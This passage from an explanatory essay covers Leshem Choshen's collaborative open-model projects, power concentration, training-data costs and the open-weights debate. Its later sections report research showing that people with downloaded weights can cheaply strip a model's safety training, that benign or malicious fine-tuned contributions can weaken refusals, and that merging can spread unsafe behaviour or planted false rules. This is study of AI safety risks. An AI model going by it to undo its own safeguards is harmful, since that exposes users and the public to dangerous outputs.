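With so little text, a university group can pretrain a model from scratch and compare it directly with everyone else's. Most researchers otherwise have to accept a pretrained model as it is, which was one of Raffel's original complaints. Limiting the text doesn't fully equalise the teams, though, because they can train on the same text many times. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to score higher.

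The project has also spread beyond English. In October 2025 Choshen shared the announcement of BabyBabelLM, which offers similar training text in 45 languages and is open to contributions. BabyLM's teams share what they learn about training, but each builds its own model rather than collaborating on one. It is also unclear how many of the competition's lessons apply to models trained on trillions of words.

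### How open model projects work in practice

Choshen's projects mostly ask outsiders for data, test results and ideas about training, and existing open projects seem to get outside help in similar areas. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects, ranging from Meta's Llama to volunteer groups. Three of the study's four authors had worked with Choshen on the human feedback paper, so they were probably already sympathetic to open collaboration.

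They found that pretraining is usually the most closed stage. Some companies keep their methods secret, and even projects that want outside contributors struggle to include them, because a large training run needs detailed planning, expensive hardware and rare skills. A developer from SpeakLeash, a Polish non-profit, said that training was done "mostly by our internal team" because few people in Poland had the expertise. Outsiders more often contribute by collecting text in their own language, checking data, writing tests or fixing training software. A native speaker can improve a Polish-language test without knowing how to train a model.

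BigScience and Marin are exceptions. BigScience, which had more than 1,000 participants from 250 organisations, built BLOOM using subsidised time on a French supercomputer. Marin, a newer project, makes its whole development process public from the first day, and people propose and review changes much as they do in open-source software. Marin is probably the closest of these projects to what Raffel had in mind.

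Such projects are unusual, however. Linåker and colleagues started with the 250 most downloaded models that met their criteria, noticed that community-driven projects were missing, and deliberately added some. Their sample therefore contains more collaboration than a typical set of popular models would.

More people take part once a model is public. They adapt it to new languages, build applications and report problems, and some publish their own fine-tuned versions. But the main way the study describes for them to influence the original model is by giving its developers feedback through bug reports and online discussions. This feedback is useful, but the developers still do the training.

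Linåker and colleagues review earlier research that suggests another obstacle. About 1% of the models on Hugging Face receive 99% of the downloads, and users tend to gather around a new model and then leave for the next. ColD Fusion needs people to return to the same model round after round. Better tools would make this easier, but contributors also need a reason to keep improving a shared model when a company has just released a stronger one for free.

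## 2025 and 2026: concentrated power and the safety debate on open models

One political reason to keep working on a shared model, even when a company gives away a better one, is to avoid concentrating power. In a Weizmann Institute of Science profile, Choshen imagines a single technology that does everything and warns that "the person who controls the technology has immense power" and will use it for their own interests.

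Choshen contrasts chatbots with Google search, which helped people find information but didn't control it. A chatbot gives one answer, and "by slightly skewing the answer, you can influence people's opinions." Choshen says this influence is a major reason to look at shared ownership and shared creation, which spread the creators' power among more people.

The comparison is a bit generous to Google, which has always influenced opinion by deciding which pages come first. But someone using a search engine can open several results and notice that they disagree, while a chatbot's answer usually comes with nothing to compare it to.

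Companies sometimes change how their models behave without telling users. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes how researchers criticised Anthropic for doing this, and the company reversed course. Konwinski's main objection is that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make. The case isn't evidence that anyone tried to sway opinion.

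A slant can also arise by accident. In August 2025 Choshen shared a dataset of 200,000 chats with 21 models in five languages. Its creators had found that the models' answers consistently reflected the values of secular, rational people who care about self-expression, which, Choshen joked, "sounds like me". This finding supports the worry about skewed answers. But if 21 models lean the same way, adding more won't help much unless different kinds of people shape them.

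In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union asks whether language models will be centralised, like nuclear power, or more democratic, like solar power. He says this depends partly on how many people can train new models and whether people can run them on their own hardware. Open weights help people run models themselves, while Choshen's projects mostly address how many people can train them.

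### The unpaid cost of training text

In September 2025 Choshen posted about another way in which a few companies benefit from many people's work. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

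cost = (number of words ÷ 30 ÷ 60) × $3.85

A trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. The estimate is deliberately low. It values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing.

Even so, the text cost at least 10 times as much as the training for every model Kandpal and Raffel studied. It cost 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, a cheaply trained Chinese model. They also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten companies, and found that it was more than a tenth of revenue for eight of them and more than the entire revenue for three.

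Choshen summarised the result as showing that the most expensive part of training is the data, and added, "Luckily (?), companies don't pay for the data". In a follow-up, Choshen (2025) called this "obviously not sustainable" and said it "kills the internet".

The estimate is good evidence of how much companies depend on other people's writing, but it doesn't show what they owe the writers. As Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge, a programmer who learns a language from a blog post and gets a raise doesn't owe the blogger a share. The text already exists, so nobody has to pay to have it written again.

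The bigger difficulty for Choshen's argument is that compulsory payment could concentrate power further, because only the richest companies could afford it. Kandpal and Raffel raise this objection themselves. They suggest royalties, which spread payments over time, and research on learning from less text, such as BabyLM. Opt-in collections like ShareLM at least have contributors' consent, but they are tiny compared with the text companies take from the web.

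### Whether shared building would spread power

Communities that merge models still depend on whoever pays for pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that stops releasing weights can't take back the ones people already have, so a community could go on improving the last open model for years. But that model would gradually fall behind, and companies would decide when the community got a new one to build on unless public or donated money paid for it.

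Building a model collaboratively also gives power to its maintainers, who choose the tests. The best reply is that contributors who distrust the maintainers can fork the model, which gives maintainers a reason to act fairly. But a fork needs its own contributors and computing power, and most users stay with the default version.

Forking doesn't solve the problem of the single answer, however, because if one collaboratively built model became everybody's assistant, its maintainers could skew its answers too. Being able to compare answers and switch models protects people, and building models collaboratively helps only as far as it makes that easier.

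Companies can also use every method that an open project publishes, and several already merge their own models. They can merge the public's contributions into a model and keep the result private. Merging therefore might not narrow the gap between companies and everyone else. But Choshen's argument doesn't depend on the open model being the best. Someone who suspects that a company's chatbot is slanted needs a decent independent model to check it against, and a slightly older one is good enough for many questions.

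Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) found in *Open (For Business)* that people often used the word "open" more as an aspiration or as marketing than as a technical description, so a company's use of the word isn't enough to establish that its model is open.

### The debate on releasing weights

Spreading control over a technology also spreads the ability to misuse it. In posts from 2025, Choshen approaches safety mainly through evaluation. In July, Choshen shared the European Commission's call for independent experts to advise on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The experts couldn't belong to a company that trains models, a condition Choshen called "smart". Neither the Weizmann profile nor the posts from July to November 2025 displayed on Choshen's Bluesky page mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control). These sources therefore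 give no basis for assigning Choshen a position on either risk.

The main argument against releasing a dangerous model is that nobody can recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that even if a website deletes its copy, people who have downloaded the weights can keep using and sharing them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix for a flaw but can't make anyone install it, whereas a closed model can be fixed for all users at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews evidence that people who have the weights can cheaply undo a model's safety training.

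Developers also can't see what people do with downloaded models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), this makes it harder to study the risks or compare them with the benefits.

Supporters of open release stress that outsiders can check a developer's claims and find flaws the developer missed. Some research on how models work is impossible without the weights. People can also adapt a model to a language that companies neglect, or run it on their own machines so that medical records stay on site. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists decentralising power among the benefits of open release, so Choshen's political concern has support among people who work on AI safety.

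Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a new release with. If criminals can already do the same things with a search engine or an older model, the new model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, is small. In 2024 a US government agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved.

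The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that marginal risk, though a sensible test for a single release, works poorly for a long series. If each new model raises the existing level of risk by 5%, which everyone accepts as small, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases, even though nobody approved an increase of that size.

It is less clear how much open weights add to the risk of losing control of AI. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave this risk off their list because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse. The Chinese company Z.AI, which releases open-weight models, co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that conclusion. The lack of evidence is also only mildly reassuring, because nobody can shut down every copy of a downloaded model that misbehaves, as a developer can with a closed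 one.

### Capabilities and rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks. The *Singapore Consensus*, published in August 2026, put the gap at "only several months", citing a 2025 estimate. If the gap stays that size, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will probably appear in a downloadable model within a year, which gives governments and companies a short time to prepare.

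*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues against a single rule for all open-weight models, because even the most downloaded ones differ greatly in ability and risk. It proposes that openness depend on demonstrated safety. This seems right for Choshen's work too. A merged RoBERTa that sorts film reviews poses little risk, but applying the same method to a leading model raises all the concerns above.

For now, developers make many of the decisions. The European Commission has enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. BISI also questions whether companies' voluntary frameworks are adequate. Tse and colleagues report that international discussions have not yet produced risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

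Their framework, which is also voluntary, sorts models into three zones. Developers release a low-risk model in full, restrict or stage the release of a riskier one, and withhold one whose risks are unacceptable. Developers must judge a model by what a skilled user could turn it into, since its built-in safeguards may not last. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, more people then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

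### What many contributors change

Most of these objections apply to any open-weight model, even one that a single company built. Building a model collaboratively adds different risks, which can arise even when the weights aren't public. For example, a group of hospitals could improve a shared model and keep its weights among themselves.

| Concern | One company's open-weight model | Hospitals' shared model with private weights |
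|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the weights | Yes | Less serious, since only members have copies |
| Strangers can remove the safeguards | Yes | Only if the weights leak |
| Nobody can monitor use | Yes | Members can agree to monitoring |
| A contribution can make the main version less safe | Only if the company accepts one | Yes |
| No one can check all the training data | The company can | Yes, if members keep their data private |

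Contributors can unintentionally make a model less safe. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. A contributor who wants only a better medical model may therefore send back one that refuses fewer dangerous requests. ColD Fusion warned about faulty and malicious uploads, but careful contributors can cause this problem too.

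The last row of the table is especially awkward for ColD Fusion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. This requires access to the data, but ColD Fusion's maintainers never see the contributors' data, so they can't check whether a contributor has put back what the base model's developers removed.

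A project could reduce several of these risks by giving the weights only to contributors it had vetted, much as GLM-5.3 went to selected partners first. But somebody would then decide who may join, which brings back some of the concentrated power that Choshen wants to avoid. That may be justified for a model with dangerous abilities, but it would be pointless for the small models in most of Choshen's experiments.

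### What merging does to bias and safety

Merging models can remove some unwanted behaviour. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) proposed in *Fuse to Forget* that averaging several models keeps what they share and loses what only one of them learned. They trained six copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and taught each copy a different false rule based on special marker words, such as labelling a review negative whenever a certain marker appeared. The averaged model lost nearly all the rules and classified ordinary reviews better than the separate models did. A single model trained on all the data together kept most of the rules.

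They then tried real social biases, using tweets labelled with their authors' age and gender. They trained one model on data that linked positive tweets to men and another on data that linked them to young people. To measure bias, they compared how often a model gave each label to the two groups, with 0 meaning no difference:

| Model | Age bias | Gender bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 0.185 | 0.122 | about 87% |
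| Average of the two | 0.063 | 0.047 | about 87% |
| One model trained on all the data | 0.099 | 0.033 | 89% |

Averaging cut both biases by more than 60% on this measure, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on the combined data reduced gender bias more and gave higher accuracy, though, so averaging is most useful when contributors can't pool their data.

A third experiment tested whether models remember their training text, which matters when that text contains personal information. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on news articles, some of which were shared by all three. On their memorization score, 1 means that a model remembers an article no better than the original GPT-2 does, and lower scores mean that it remembers more. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. A model made by averaging the three copies scored about 0.66 on articles that only one copy had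 seen, but 0.24 on the shared ones.

This is probably the best technical support for Choshen's political argument, although the paper doesn't present it that way. If one contributor tries to slant a model, averaging it with many others should weaken the slant. But a slant that most contributors share will survive, and people who train on similar web text probably share many. Averaging could also remove an uncommon but valuable point of view. The experiments tested only simple averaging, and only on BERT and GPT-2, which are small, old models.

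Later work used merging to preserve the effects of safety training. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which recovered much of the safety lost in fine-tuning and also improved performance on the new task. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) combined the weight changes of medical and financial models with those from safety training. The merged models were much safer and lost little or none of their specialist ability.

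*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examined merges between a pretrained model and its instruction-following version. As the pretrained model's share grew, the merged models did worse on a test of toxic text, but their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that merging them adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the less safe pretrained model. The argument is reasonable for merges between two public versions of one model, but it doesn't cover a contributor who adds new hazardous knowledge.

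Other results are less reassuring. Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging one unsafe model with safe ones can make the result unsafe, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* also warns that careless merging can spread a security weakness from one model to the merged version. These findings are compatible with *Fuse to Forget*, in which behaviour that only one model had learned mostly faded, because a large enough update can still dominate an average.

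Choudhary and colleagues found an example of this with two safety skills. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, to grade how harmful a medical request is on a four-point scale, and another to refuse harmful requests. They merged the two in four ways, including plain averaging and TIES-Merging. The separate grading model was right 77% of the time, but none of the merged models was right more than 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Merging reduced refusals much less. The merged models refused 81% to 85% of harmful requests, compared with 88% for the separate refusal model.

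The refusal model's updates were four to five times larger, partly because it had trained on far more examples. When the team trained both models on the same number of examples, three of the four methods still lost the grading skill. The fourth, a variant of TIES-Merging, kept slightly more of it but lost most of the refusals. The team tested one small model and one pair of skills, so other merges may go better.

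The result suggests that in an open project, a contributor who trains longer or on more data may get more influence over the shared model, whether or not that contribution matters more. It also suggests that maintainers need to test more than refusals. The original Gemma model refused only 29% of the harmful requests, so maintainers who tested only refusals would have seen a large improvement in all four merges and missed the loss of the grading skill.
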